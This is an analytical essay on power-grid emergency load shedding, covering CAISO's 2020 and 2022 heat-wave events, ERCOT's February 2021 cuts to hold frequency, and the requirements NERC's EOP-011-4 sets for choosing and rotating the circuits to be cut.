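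If the utilities cut the same load that they had armed, CAISO's total reserve did not change. Cutting 1,000 MW of demand freed 1,000 MW of running generation, which replaced the same amount of slow reserve with fast reserve.

Without fast reserves, losing Diablo Canyon or the DC line could have caused uncontrolled outages and destabilized the rest of the western grid. The risk was higher than usual that Friday because wildfires were burning near the DC line and other major lines. Friday's cuts left at most about 2,000 MWh of demand unserved. A ten-hour blackout of CAISO's whole area at that evening's load would have left more than 400,000 MWh unserved, so the cuts were worthwhile if they lowered the chance of such a blackout by about half a percentage point.

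### Room for judgment in the reserve rule

The rule was less firm than CAISO's explanation suggests. Its regional version had required a Balancing Authority to hold half its Contingency Reserve as spinning reserve, but the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability in the West, suspended that requirement for a field trial in May 2017. The trial was still running in August 2020. WECC's *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* (2021) mentions one unnamed Balancing Authority that was still holding half, and warns that this could prevent operators from meeting the reserve requirement in other ways during an emergency. CAISO's stated reason for cutting load fits that description.

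The suspension left the amount of spinning reserve to CAISO's judgment, but running with little of it was still unsafe, because operators need up to ten minutes to disconnect armed load and the loss of a line affects the grid at once. Of the six western Balancing Authorities that declared an EEA 3 during the heat wave, only CAISO cut firm load. The comparison is rough, since the other five had different plants and imports, and several entities told WECC that one more failure would have forced them to cut load too.

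WECC also found that operators disagreed about another part of the rule. A Balancing Authority has 60 minutes to rebuild its reserve after an event that requires using it, but some operators were unsure whether they could use Contingency Reserve for a shortage that no such event had caused. On Saturday, if CAISO had been able to treat Panoche's sudden drop at 6:13 p.m. as such an event, it would have had until 7:13 to recover, and the wind picked up by 6:48. But operators could not count on the wind at 6:28, and Panoche accounted for only about half of the 500 MW.

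### Planning, the market and exports

California's planners require electricity suppliers to contract for enough capacity to meet a typical year's peak demand, plus 15 per cent. Six percentage points of that margin cover reserves, and the other nine cover plant outages and hotter weather than in a typical year. All suppliers had met their obligations for August 2020, but the heat was so severe that it would be expected only once in 35 years.

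On Saturday the need at the peak was slightly below what the planners had provided for, so the margin alone does not explain the outages. The cuts came later in the evening, when solar plants produced 35 to 40 per cent less than the planning rules credited them with. The rules assumed that if there was enough capacity for the peak hour, there would be enough for every other hour, which stopped being true as California built more solar power. Breakdowns and heat also left gas plants 1,400 to 2,000 MW short, more than the load CAISO cut on either day.

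Market design made the shortage worse. Suppliers buy most of their power a day ahead, and for Friday they scheduled 3,386 MW less than the actual peak. The market treated the difference as surplus, and traders' convergence bids (financial bids not backed by physical power) added to the apparent supply. CAISO then ran a check against its own demand forecast, which should have exposed the gap, but an earlier software change hid it. The results wrongly showed that California had enough power to export. CAISO suspended convergence bidding for a few days from 18 August and corrected the check in September.

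Critics put more weight on the exports. Coastside Buzz's *Clean Coalition Presents* (2021), an announcement for a clean-energy group's webinar, argues that CAISO's rules let more than 4,000 MW leave the state that day and that this contributed significantly to the blackouts. That is a gross figure, so it does not by itself show that the 1,000 MW cut was avoidable. CAISO (2020), a presentation of its market monitor's findings, shows that other imports and transfers offset exports in the key hours. Stopping exports at 6:30 p.m. would also have taken power from neighbours that were also short. It would have been better to limit exports the day before, when buyers could still have looked elsewhere.

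A stronger public appeal might have made cutting load unnecessary. The Twitter account CAISO used for conservation alerts had 8,000 followers. On Sunday 16 August the governor declared a state of emergency, which allowed wider use of backup generators and ships' engines, and from Monday to Wednesday peak demand was as much as 4,000 MW below forecast. Some of that difference may have been forecasting error rather than conservation, since WECC found that forecasts across the West had been too low on the two days of the outages and too high afterwards. But CAISO had needed a reduction of only 1,000 MW on Friday 14 August.

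### New alert names and the evening of 6 September 2022

CAISO had used its own alerts, warnings and numbered stages since 1998. On 1 May 2022 it replaced them with an EEA Watch and EEA 1, 2 and 3 to match its neighbours and the Reliability Coordinator's procedures, according to CAISO's *Notification of Revised Drafts for Review of ISO Operating Procedures* (2022). Four months later the Associated Press (2022) still referred to a "stage 3 alert".

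That alert was an EEA 3, which CAISO declared at 5:17 p.m. on 6 September 2022, during another heat wave and record demand. FOX 11's *What is an Energy Emergency Alert* reports that the state then sent a text alert to 27 million phones, and that Governor Gavin Newsom said demand fell by about 2,600 MW within 45 minutes. CAISO ordered no rotating outages.

The text message probably caused much of the fall in demand, though some of it may have been the ordinary evening decline, and CAISO was also calling on emergency programmes. *September Heatwave Analysis* (Bautista Alderete, 2022), a CAISO presentation, attributes the outcome to several factors, including extra contracted capacity and better coordination. The appeal also reached far more people than the one in August 2020.

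Some customers lost power that evening anyway. The Northern California Power Agency (NCPA) passes CAISO's instructions to a group of municipal utilities. In its own statement, NCPA says that CAISO contacted its dispatch centre at 5:53 p.m. with an order that the dispatcher took as a request to shed 46.02 MW. The dispatcher told Alameda, Lodi, Santa Clara, Palo Alto, Healdsburg and Ukiah to cut power, and learned of the mistake only when calling CAISO to report that the outages had begun. CAISO's chief executive, Elliot Mainzer, confirmed that CAISO had not ordered the outages and blamed "confusion and misunderstanding", according to Planetizen's *Disaster Averted* (2022).

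The instruction covered about 35,000 customers, but fewer may have lost power. Palo Alto counted about 1,700 customers disconnected for roughly half an hour (Palo Alto Daily Post, *Mistake leads to blackout in Palo Alto*, 2022). Alameda's utility said 1,400 of its customers were out for an hour (Kiowa County Press, *California power grid operator says miscommunication caused unnecessary blackouts*). CBS News' *Mistaken power outages may have "inadvertently" helped prevent rolling blackouts* suggests that the error helped the grid, but the 46 MW involved was less than 2 per cent of the fall in demand that Newsom reported.

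CAISO's public notice that evening had told utilities to "stand by for operating instructions". According to the Associated Press report *California faces another day of grid-straining extreme heat*, carried by Fire Fighting in Canada, the dispatcher misread an order to prepare to cut as an order to cut. The two are easy to confuse because a utility must know its exact share to prepare, and an exact share sounds like an order to cut. NERC's heading for EEA 3 doesn't distinguish them, since it covers load cuts that are "imminent or in progress". The repetition that COM-002 requires for spoken orders can catch this error only if the dispatcher repeats the action ("stand ready to cut" or "cut now") as well as the number of megawatts.

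## Texas, February 2021: cutting load to hold frequency

In the early hours of Monday 15 February 2021, six months after California's load cuts, operators at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) ordered cuts about ten times as large in 40 minutes. They did so because frequency was falling and they had almost no other means left to stop it.

ERCOT is the RC and BA for about 90 per cent of Texas's demand. Its grid is a separate interconnection, and its direct-current ties to neighbouring grids can bring in at most 1,220 MW, so it had to meet its shortage inside Texas. The same storm hit MISO and SPP, which together imported nearly 13,000 MW, mostly from milder regions to the east, and cut 3,418 MW of load at their worst points.

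The fullest account of the night is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central* (2021), a joint staff report by FERC and NERC. Magness (2021), then ERCOT's chief executive, presented the company's preliminary figures to its board in *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event*, nine days after the cuts began. The two accounts agree on the size of every order to cut load.

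### From midnight to 1:20 a.m.

ERCOT had a week's warning of the extreme cold. It issued a notice on 8 February, cancelled maintenance affecting more than 1,600 pieces of transmission equipment and, by its own account, had all available generation on line on Sunday the 14th. Demand that evening reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. The previous September, ERCOT had predicted a winter peak of 57,699 MW, according to Utility Dive. The plants kept running through the peak, and at 9:58 p.m. ERCOT cancelled its warning of a reserve shortage. Plants began to fail at about 10 p.m., and within three hours Texas lost roughly another 6,000 MW, more than half of it because equipment froze.

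ERCOT's procedures set numerical thresholds for the three alert levels, based mainly on responsive reserve, the capacity that reacts automatically when frequency drops. ERCOT wants at least 2,300 MW of it, enough to cover the simultaneous loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit. The operator declares an EEA 1 when the reserve falls below 2,300 MW and is not expected to recover within 30 minutes. The threshold for EEA 2 is 1,750 MW, or a frequency that operators cannot keep above 59.91 hertz, and the threshold for EEA 3 is 1,430 MW. These thresholds left the operators little to decide about the alerts, which they declared at 12:15, 1:07 and 1:20 a.m.

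At EEA 2, ERCOT's operators called on large customers who had agreed to interruptions, which lowered demand by 423 MW in about five minutes. Those customers' equipment also disconnects automatically if frequency falls to 59.7 hertz, and ERCOT lets such load supply up to 60 per cent of its responsive reserve. Once operators have disconnected that load manually, it can no longer help stop a sudden fall in frequency.

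### Five orders in forty minutes

| Time | Frequency (hertz) | Responsive reserve (MW) | Order | Total firm load ordered off (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | 1,377 (at 1:18) | Cut 1,000 MW | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | 1,267 | Cut 1,000 MW | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | 1,435 | Cut 3,000 MW | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | 1,403 | Cut 3,500 MW | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | 59.689 (at 1:57), rising | 1,556 (at 1:57) | Cut 2,000 MW | 10,500 |
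| By 2:30 | 60.062 | 3,017 | Reconnect 1,500 MW | 9,000 |

The first order, to cut 1,000 MW, resembled California's. Frequency was only slightly low, but reserve had dropped below the minimum. The cut brought frequency back to 60 hertz in six minutes.

Plants then began failing faster. Between 1:35 and 1:44 a.m. Texas lost more than 1,500 MW of generation, and by 1:49 it had lost another 1,712 MW from five more generators. Frequency fell from 59.978 to 59.504 hertz in 14 minutes. Operators issued the remaining four orders to cut load in an attempt to catch up with these losses.

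### How large a block, and how soon the next

An operator deciding how much load to cut has no instrument that shows the shortfall, and the readings for generation and load are little help. In FERC and NERC's figures, load was about 1,200 MW above generation both at 1:49, when frequency was falling, and at 2:09, when it had recovered. The constant gap was probably imports over the ties. The formula given earlier for the fall in frequency, used with the stored energy ERCOT recorded that night, gives an average net imbalance of only about 10 MW between 1:44 and 1:49, too little to pick out of readings above 60,000 MW. Other generators, and customers' motors that drew less power as they slowed, were making up nearly all of each loss, but frequency ended lower each time.

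The reserve reading was misleading too. ERCOT later found that some companies had not promptly updated the reserve figures for their units. At 1:54, with frequency at its lowest point of the night, the reading was still 1,044 MW. Any reserve that was available would have responded by then, so part of that 1,044 MW probably did not exist.

Orders also take time to work. Utilities open most breakers by remote control, but they need a moment to choose circuits, and for some circuits they have to send a crew. ERCOT ordered 4,000 MW of new cuts at 1:45 and 1:50, but by 1:54 load was only 1,100 MW lower than at 1:45, and some of that drop came from slowing motors and automatic relays. Most of the relief came between 1:57 and 2:09, when load fell by about 5,700 MW. The operator who ordered a 1,000 MW cut at 1:45 was therefore choosing an amount for conditions about ten minutes later, and that amount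 was less than the generation lost in the previous ten minutes.

There was still a reasonable case for cutting only a small block. Ten minutes earlier, reserve had been 1,694 MW, above the EEA 3 threshold, and the first cut had worked. In the previous comparable storm, in February 2011, ERCOT never had to cut more than 4,000 MW, and frequency never fell below 59.58 hertz. By Magness's rule of thumb, a megawatt supplies about 200 homes at peak demand, so cutting another 1,000 MW meant perhaps 200,000 homes without heat on a freezing night.

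However, the operators had one good sign that the grid could no longer absorb the loss of a generator. At 1:18 a unit producing only 133 MW had tripped, which lowered the frequency of the whole interconnection by 0.031 hertz. FERC and NERC attribute the size of the drop to generators already running at full output. With no automatic response left, each further loss would lower the frequency unless operators cut load to match. The rate at which plants were failing was therefore a better guide than the reserve reading to how much load to cut next, and by that measure the second order should have been two or three times as large.

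Deciding when to stop cutting load was no easier. At 1:55 ERCOT ordered 3,500 MW of cuts, its largest block, just before frequency began to rise. At 2:00, with frequency climbing quickly, it ordered 2,000 MW more because seven generators totalling 1,165 MW were tripping or running down. Cuts from the earlier orders kept arriving after frequency passed 60 hertz at 2:02, and it rose to 60.094. By 2:30 ERCOT had told utilities to reconnect 1,500 MW. If those customers never needed to lose power, the excess came to roughly 750 MWh. That was a small excess to accept when operators could not tell which plant would fail next, although a much larger one could have pushed frequency high enough to trip generators.

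### The nine-minute timer

At 1:51 a.m. frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz, which started a timer on the relays that protect power plants from running too slowly. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW, more than a quarter of the generation still running. Frequency was below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds and reached its low of 59.304 hertz (59.302 in ERCOT's record) at 1:54.

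The well-known figure of 4 minutes and 37 seconds is the time that remained on the timer. In written questions published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), Representative Michael Burgess quoted ERCOT as saying the grid was that close to collapse. ERCOT replied more cautiously that Texas could have had a blackout if operators had not cut substantial demand. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT began cutting load only after those minutes below the limit, but the first order had gone out half an hour before frequency crossed it. The problem was that the early blocks were small and the later ones took minutes to arrive.

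ERCOT's settings made this range of frequency especially dangerous. Its first automatic load-shedding relays operate at 59.3 hertz. Between 59.3 and 59.4 the generators' timer runs while no automatic relay cuts firm load, so the grid can sit there until the timer expires unless people act. ERCOT's grid sat in exactly that band. (Relays did cut about 276 MW, because frequency came so close to their setting.)

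If operators had ordered the 3,000 MW and 3,500 MW cuts five minutes later, frequency might have fallen below 59.3 hertz. The first block of relays would then have cut 5 per cent of load, about 3,000 MW. That could have saved the grid, but FERC and NERC warn that an automatic cut on top of the manual ones might also have pushed frequency or local voltage too high and tripped more plants. They think only a detailed simulation could determine which would have happened.

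The other possibility is that frequency would have stayed in the band until 2:00 and 17,000 MW of generation would have been lost at once. The three blocks of automatic relays cover 25 per cent of load, which at 1:54 was about 15,400 MW. That is less than the generation lost, even before subtracting any relay circuits that utilities had already opened by hand. Based on the stored energy ERCOT recorded, frequency would have begun to fall at 1.5 to 2 hertz per second and passed the last relay setting, 58.5 hertz, in roughly half a second. Manual cuts already under way might have covered the difference, but a new order would have come too late. According to S&P Global (2021), Magness told the board that a systemwide shutdown could have damaged generating units and cut off millions more people, and would have made restoration much slower.

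### Twenty thousand megawatts, and the way back to zero

As more plants failed on Monday, ERCOT ordered larger cuts, which reached 20,000 MW by about 7 p.m. That was roughly a quarter of the 76,819 MW that ERCOT estimates customers would have used at the peak. At the worst point, 52,277 MW of generating capacity was unavailable, nearly half of the installed total. On Tuesday some units came back and others failed, and Texas RE's *Update on Winter 2021 Event* (2021) puts that day's controlled outages at between 15,000 and 19,500 MW. Milder weather on Wednesday let ERCOT reduce its orders in steps. At 11:55 p.m. it told utilities to restore the remaining load, after 70.5 hours of load shedding, compared with 7.5 hours in 2011.

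Restoring load risks another shortage within hours. Responsive reserve dropped below 1,430 MW for another 1.9 hours on Tuesday and 0.7 hours on Wednesday, so ERCOT was reconnecting customers with little reserve. Reconnected customers also draw more power than they did before a long outage, because all the heaters on a feeder run at once instead of cycling on and off at different times. Texas RE lists this effect, known as cold load pickup, with ice damage among the difficulties of restoration on Thursday. According to a presentation ERCOT (2021) prepared for a Texas House committee, its staff reviewed forecasts on Wednesday for the next two morning peaks, discussed with utilities the return of homes and industry, and encouraged large customers who respond to prices to come back slowly.

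ERCOT also stayed at EEA 3 until 9 a.m. on Friday, 33 hours after ordering the last load back. The delay is consistent with the rule that a BA must be able to meet both its load and its reserve requirement before an alert ends. ERCOT's staff were also weighing whether lower market prices would leave fewer generators available for the coming peaks. EOP-011 contains no guidance on how operators should treat that question.

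### Fixed shares and the failure to rotate

ERCOT owns no lines and opens no feeders. It splits each load-shed order automatically among 17 TOPs, each with a fixed percentage.

| Transmission Operator | Share | Of the first 1,000 MW | Of 10,500 MW | Of 20,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncor | 36.01% | 360 MW | 3,781 MW | 7,202 MW |
| CenterPoint | 24.83% | 248 MW | 2,607 MW | 4,966 MW |
| AEP Texas Central | 8.70% | 87 MW | 914 MW | 1,740 MW |
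| CPS Energy (San Antonio) | 6.79% | 68 MW | 713 MW | 1,358 MW |
| Austin Energy | 3.71% | 37 MW | 390 MW | 742 MW |
| Lamar County Electric Cooperative | 0.07% | 0.7 MW | 7 MW | 14 MW |

Fixed shares suit an emergency measured in minutes because nobody has to negotiate, and each control room can calculate its cut as soon as it hears the total. Utilities tend to cut slightly more than their share to be safe, so the grid gets slightly more relief than ERCOT orders. However, the percentages don't account for how much load each utility can cut and rotate. This hardly matters at 1,000 MW, but at 20,000 MW it meant some utilities had no circuits left to rotate.

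The utilities had planned for much smaller and shorter cuts. They could not cut circuits that served hospitals, police stations, water plants and other critical customers, and ERCOT required them to keep at least 25 per cent of load on circuits with automatic relays. Often, all the other circuits were already off. Austin Energy's general manager said during the storm that the city had nothing left to switch off so that it could restore customers who had lost power. Some people went without power for as long as four days, partly because of fallen lines and ice damage, and because crews had to reconnect some circuits by hand.

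ERCOT's operators could relax one of these constraints. Several times they advised utilities to meet their shares by cutting circuits from the second block of automatic relays, which meant the relays could no longer drop those circuits if frequency plunged again. Some utilities, though, had more load on relay circuits than they needed for protection. One TOP reported that more than 60 per cent of its remaining load was on relay circuits, because manual cuts had removed so much of the rest. With good enough real-time measurements, it could have rotated outages through the surplus circuits and still kept its 25 per cent.

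### Cutting off the power plants' own fuel

Gas wells, processing plants and some pipeline equipment run on electricity. When utilities cut the feeders that supplied them, less gas reached power plants, some of those plants produced less, and ERCOT had to keep more load off. ERCOT did not anticipate this because it does not choose the feeders and knew of a critical gas site only if the owner had told the local utility. Most of the production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not protected from load shedding. One reason was that a Texas application form for critical status excluded "field services", the category gas producers usually put themselves in.

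At least one gas producer had even enrolled some of its sites in ERCOT's demand response. The fuel supply from that company began to suffer at the step before load shedding, when ERCOT called on customers who had agreed to be interrupted.

According to FERC and NERC, it is unknown how much of the fall in gas production was due to load shedding. Loss of electricity accounted for 23.5 per cent of the fall over the whole storm, and freezing and other weather problems for 58 per cent. But ice was bringing down power lines in the same days, and nobody recorded which sites lost power because a line fell and which because a utility cut it off.

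The timing data suggest that load shedding had a real but secondary effect on gas supply. Sixty per cent of the gas-fired units that had fuel trouble during the storm had it before operators cut any firm load. In the 24 hours from 9 a.m. on 14 February, most of which came before the first order, loss of power caused 18.1 per cent of the drop in gas production. On the worst day, three days later, it caused 21.6 per cent. Because the total drop was growing, a nearly steady share still meant more gas lost to power cuts each day, and with 20,000 MW of customer load cut off, even a modest amount of extra fuel would have helped. The evidence supports protecting gas sites from power cuts, but not the stronger claim that load shedding brought on the fuel crisis.

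When a utility exempts a feeder to protect a gas compressor or wellhead, the feeder's other customers also keep power, and customers on the remaining feeders go without it for longer. Two utilities in SPP's area limited these exemptions by contacting gas companies during the storm and sparing only the sites without their own generators. That works for a cut of a few hundred megawatts, but Texas utilities had to cut thousands of megawatts within minutes.

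### From the recommendations to EOP-011

Most parts of FERC and NERC's first recommendation concern freeze protection at power plants, which NERC has put in a separate standard, EOP-012. Three parts concern emergency operations and shaped the revision of EOP-011:

- BAs should stop counting critical gas sites as demand response.
- Utilities should give gas companies criteria for identifying their critical sites, ask them to do so, and protect those sites from manual and automatic cuts.
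- TOPs and local utilities should keep the circuits for manual cuts separate from those with automatic relays, and use relay circuits only as a last resort, starting with the block that operates at the lowest frequency.

EOP-011-4 adopts all three, with softer wording on the last. It leaves the use of relay circuits to the System Operator's judgment, whereas the recommendation would have set a threshold and an order for using them. The recommendation is better for a night like 15 February because it would have steered ERCOT's utilities away from the second block and towards the third, which the grid was least likely to need.

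The failure to rotate outages, which caused much of the harm to customers, led to weaker measures. FERC and NERC recommended that utilities look for ways to improve rotation in their plans, for example by using remote-controlled switches to divide long feeders, but they did not ask for a mandatory requirement. Texas Senate Bill 3, a June 2021 law, provides for at least one load-shed drill each summer and each winter, which NERC's EOP-011-4 does not. The law also required state regulators to write rules on which gas facilities count as critical, and limited that status to facilities prepared to run in severe weather.

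Utilities do not have to comply with the federal rules on gas sites until April 2027, six winters after the storm, so the winter of 2025/26 could not test the rules as binding requirements. A winter in which plants keep running gives evidence about freeze protection, fuel and the weather, but not about load-shed plans. The first full winter with the gas rules in force will be 2027/28.

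## Choosing which circuits can be cut

When an order to cut load arrives, the System Operator opens feeders from a list that a planner drew up months earlier. Operators can cut some of the listed feeders in rotation, others have relays that cut them automatically, and others stay on because they serve critical loads, meaning customers whose loss of power would endanger the public or the grid. This sorting is crude because it applies to whole feeders. A hospital that draws 0.5 MW may keep power on for another 4.5 MW of homes and shops on its feeder, and the planner then has to find those 5 MW elsewhere.

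Part 1.2.5 of R1 in EOP-011-4 sets out what the TOP's plan must provide for. R8 repeats these provisions for the distribution companies and Transmission Owners that help the TOP cut load.

### From one sentence to five provisions

NERC's *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, which merged three older standards, covered the choice of circuits in a single sentence. NERC's *EOP-011-3 Emergency Operations* (2022), drafted the year after the Texas storm, split that sentence up and added to it. EOP-011-4 replaced EOP-011-3 before the earlier version took effect.

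| Version | Wording on load shedding |
|---|---|
| EOP-011-1 | Manual cuts must minimize overlap with automatic ones, and operators must be able to make them in an adequate time |
| EOP-011-3, May 2022 draft | Adds least overlap with critical loads, and a limit on using UFLS and UVLS circuits for manual cuts |
| EOP-011-4, February 2023 draft | Adds critical natural gas loads, automatic load shedding, and duties for distribution companies |
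| EOP-011-4, August 2023 draft | Counts critical loads only if they are "essential to the reliability of the BES"; adds the yearly notice in R7 and a 30-month deadline |
| EOP-011-4, approved text | Names UFLS and UVLS instead of "automatic" load shedding; gas loads are critical "as defined by the Applicable Entity" |

NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for EOP-011-4* (2023) explains that the drafting team added distribution companies to the standard because transmission operators often depend on them to cut load. The team left out planning bodies, which the recommendation after the storm had also named, because they do not cut load. It added automatic load shedding because a gas compressor can be on a feeder with underfrequency relays as easily as on one that operators open by hand.

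The second draft used the word "automatic". In NERC's *Comment Report* (2023) on that draft, the ISO/RTO Council, which speaks for grid operators such as ERCOT, MISO and PJM, pointed out that the word also covers remedial action schemes. These are pre-programmed responses, often to the loss of a particular line, and they fall under a different standard. The approved text, which PJM (2026) reproduces, drops "automatic" and names undervoltage load shedding (UVLS) and underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) instead.

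The phrase "essential to the reliability of the BES" narrowed the protection for critical loads. BES stands for Bulk Electric System, NERC's term for the high-voltage grid that its standards cover. Read literally, the provision no longer covers hospitals, because they are not essential to the grid's reliability. Utilities still spare hospitals under state rules and their own policies, but a NERC auditor would struggle to cite a transmission operator for putting one on the list for rotating outages.

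### What the planner decides and what an auditor can check

Part 1.2.5.1 requires manual load shedding that operators can carry out in a time "adequate for mitigating the Emergency". The planner has to decide how many minutes that is and which feeders operators can cut in that time. Operators must disconnect load that counts as reserve within 10 or 15 minutes, and may have up to 30 for an overloaded line. A careful planner uses the shortest of these limits and records how many megawatts the control room can drop within it. An auditor can check that the plan provides for timely load shedding and, if the company has cut load since the plan was written, compare the plan with the times in the breaker logs.

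To keep critical loads off the lists for manual and automatic cuts, as Part 1.2.5.2 requires, the planner needs a register of critical customers and the feeder that supplies each one. The register goes out of date easily because utilities move customers between feeders for maintenance or after storm damage, and a water pump may end up on a feeder that the plan treats as ordinary. An auditor can compare the register with the load-shed list, count the feeders that appear on both, and ask when each was last updated. But the requirement is only to "minimize" the overlap, so the auditor has no number to judge the count against.

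Part 1.2.5.3 applies the same word to the overlap between circuits for manual cuts and circuits with UFLS or UVLS relays. The planner has more control over this overlap, since the utility chose where to put its relays and can move them. Moving them costs money and requires field work, and a small utility with few feeders may be unable to avoid some overlap. The auditor can again count the overlap and ask why the utility did not reduce it.

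Part 1.2.5.4 limits the manual use of relay circuits to situations where system conditions warrant it. A planner can copy that phrase into the plan and leave the operator on shift to interpret it, or can specify the conditions. If the plan only repeats the standard, an auditor reviewing an emergency has nothing to compare the operator's decision with. Companies are less comfortable writing a plan that gives figures, because it can be violated, but it is more useful to the operator during an emergency.

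### Critical gas loads without a definition

The fifth provision requires the TOP to identify and prioritize critical natural gas loads, such as the compressors that push gas through a pipeline to a power plant. Each company that has to comply, called the "Applicable Entity", defines which loads are critical. Many in the industry had asked for a firmer definition. In NERC's *Comment Report* (2023) on the first draft, WECC called the word "critical" ambiguous and wanted the standard to adopt the description in the storm recommendations, which covers gas facilities whose loss of power could reduce the supply to gas-fired generators. A forum of utilities in the Midwest offered a similar definition. ReliabilityFirst, which monitors compliance around the Great Lakes and in the mid-Atlantic, warned that a BA, a TOP and a distribution company could disagree about whether the same load was critical.

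The drafting team replied that any definition might be too broad and would add little clarity, because gas systems differ so much. It compared Texas and Vermont. Texas treats a forced stoppage of gas transport as "major" only if it disrupts more than 200 million cubic feet a day. Vermont used less than 40 million cubic feet a day on average in 2021, so a threshold that suits Texas would leave Vermont with no critical gas loads.

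That example rules out a definition based on volume, but WECC and the Midwestern forum wanted to define the loads by their effect on generators, which works in a state of any size. The better argument against their wording is that almost any wellhead "could" affect some generator's supply. The team was right to worry about long lists. In its words, "If everything is critical, then nothing is truly critical." A definition limited to facilities whose loss would force a named power plant to cut output would have avoided both problems, though someone would still have had to identify those facilities.

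Electric companies often cannot identify critical gas facilities alone. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission in the Pacific Northwest, told NERC that it had neither the information nor the authority to designate them. FirstEnergy, a utility group in PJM's area, wanted gas companies to be required to provide lists and addresses. The drafting team answered in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023) that it could not compel them. Federal law limits NERC's authority to the bulk power system, and NERC (2026) told FERC in January that this excludes natural gas infrastructure, except for assets that may be part of power system facilities.

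The team did put its effort into how to rank the loads. The storm recommendations had spoken of "protecting" them, which the team thought unreasonable as a general rule. Its example method has three steps:

- Exclude the most important gas loads from manual and automatic cuts altogether.
- Cut other critical gas loads by hand only if the size of the order leaves no alternative.
- Where such loads must stay on UFLS circuits, put them on the relays that operate last.

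Compressors on pipelines that feed power plants rank above gas wells. FERC still described it as essential to "protect" gas loads that serve generators when it approved the standard, although the standard requires only that companies identify and prioritize those loads.

The team recommended guidance from the Public Utility Commission of Texas as a model, apparently the commission's *Critical Natural Gas Guidance*. That document expects each utility to develop its own classes of critical load, and its recommendations are all voluntary. A planner who follows it therefore still has to rely on their own judgment. The auditor can check that the company has a definition, has applied it and has asked gas companies for information, but a narrow definition applied consistently would probably pass. The summary in Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* is even looser, stating that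 TOPs "shall consider the impacts" of load shedding on these loads.

### Thirty months from notification

Distribution companies and Transmission Owners that receive a TOP's yearly R7 notice for the first time have 30 months to produce the load-shedding plan that R8 requires, and must give it to the TOP for review.

The TOPs had to make their first identification and notification when EOP-011-4 took effect on 1 October 2024. A distribution company has 30 months from the date its TOP notifies it, even if the TOP notifies late and so may break R7. A company notified on 1 October 2024 has until 1 April 2027, and one first notified on 1 October 2026 has until 1 April 2029. In Ontario, IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for EOP-011-2, EOP-011-3, EOP-011-4* gives the TOPs until 1 April 2027 for their own Part 1.2.5. A TOP may therefore have a complete plan on paper for two winters before one of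 the companies that would open breakers under it is required to have its own.

NERC allowed this much time because the companies must deal with gas firms and some had never been subject to the standard, according to its *Implementation Plan* (2023). NERC also expected physical changes, which could include moving relays or installing remote control. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, suggested letting a TOP extend the period where conditions justified it.

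Several commenters asked what the notice was for. Hydro One, Ontario's main transmission company, thought the requirement did not make clear what the TOP was notifying companies of, and FirstEnergy would not support it without knowing what PJM would expect. R7 does not require the TOP to state a number of megawatts or minutes. An auditor can check the date and the list of recipients, but a company could receive a valid notice that tells it almost nothing about the cut it must plan for. The review of the company's plan is also weak, because R4 can force a TOP to fix its own plan but does not bind the distribution company.

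### The arithmetic of rotation

A hypothetical utility has a peak load of 3,000 MW. Feeders that serve critical loads carry 600 MW, and a separate set with UFLS relays carries 750 MW. That leaves 1,650 MW for rotating outages. The number of groups is 1,650 MW divided by the size of the load-shedding order. If each turn lasts 30 minutes, a full round takes 30 minutes times the number of groups.

| Order | Groups | Each feeder is off for | Hours off per day |
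|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 5.5 | 30 minutes in every 165 | 4.4 |
| 600 MW | 2.75 | 30 minutes in every 82.5 | 8.7 |
| 900 MW | 1.8 | 30 minutes in every 55 | 13.1 |
| 1,500 MW | 1.1 | 30 minutes in every 33 | 21.8 |

Half a group causes no difficulty at 300 MW, because eleven turns cover the list exactly twice. At 1,500 MW the order takes 91 per cent of the rotating load, and the figures in the table become impractical because no operator would reconnect a feeder for only three minutes. The operator would keep half-hour turns and reconnect 150 MW at a time, so each customer would get 30 minutes of power after five hours without. The wait would be longer in winter because of cold load pickup. If a returning feeder draws twice its usual load, the operator can reconnect only 75 MW at a time, and the wait doubles to more than ten hours.

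The pool's size also changes with the hour. At night, with load at 1,800 MW, the same feeders carry 990 MW, and an order to shed 300 MW leaves each one dark for 30 minutes in every 99. A group sized at 300 MW from peak readings would shed only 180 MW at that hour, so the control room needs current readings for each feeder.

### Remote control and field crews

If each feeder carries 5 MW, rotating 300 MW of outages by remote control means closing 60 breakers and opening 60 others every half hour, or four operations a minute. Software that opens a whole group on one command makes this manageable, but an operator who has to select each breaker separately would have little attention left for anything else. If the returning group comes on before the next group goes off, demand briefly exceeds supply by 300 MW.

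Where a substation lacks remote control, a crew has to drive there to open the breaker by hand, then wait or return to close it. Such circuits can contribute to a long cut but are of little use in a 30-minute rotation, as PG&E's customers found in August 2020 when crews had to restore their power. If a third of the example's 330 rotating feeders depend on crews, the pool for fast rotation falls to 1,100 MW, and a 300 MW order leaves each remaining feeder dark for 30 minutes in every 110 instead of every 165. The planner can ease this by giving the crew-operated feeders turns of several hours, which spreads the outage over more people but leaves some of them without power for longer at a time.

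Correcting the critical-load list during an emergency also takes staff time. The two utilities in SPP's area that checked with gas companies during the February 2021 storm probably had that time because the central states cut only about a sixth as much load as Texas did. It is safer to ask about backup generators when compiling the list.

### When rotation runs out

An order to cut 1,500 MW leaves the example's planner with three poor choices. Sparing the relay and critical feeders keeps the ordinary ones dark for almost 22 hours a day, which can kill people in freezing weather. Adding some of the critical feeders helps only modestly. If the planner judges 300 MW of the 600 MW to be lower priority, the pool grows to 1,950 MW and each feeder in it is dark for about 18.5 hours a day. The drafting team accepts that operators may need to cut some critical loads once they have exhausted other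 options. Gas compressors should be cut last, because a 5 MW feeder might supply a compressor that keeps a 500 MW power plant running.

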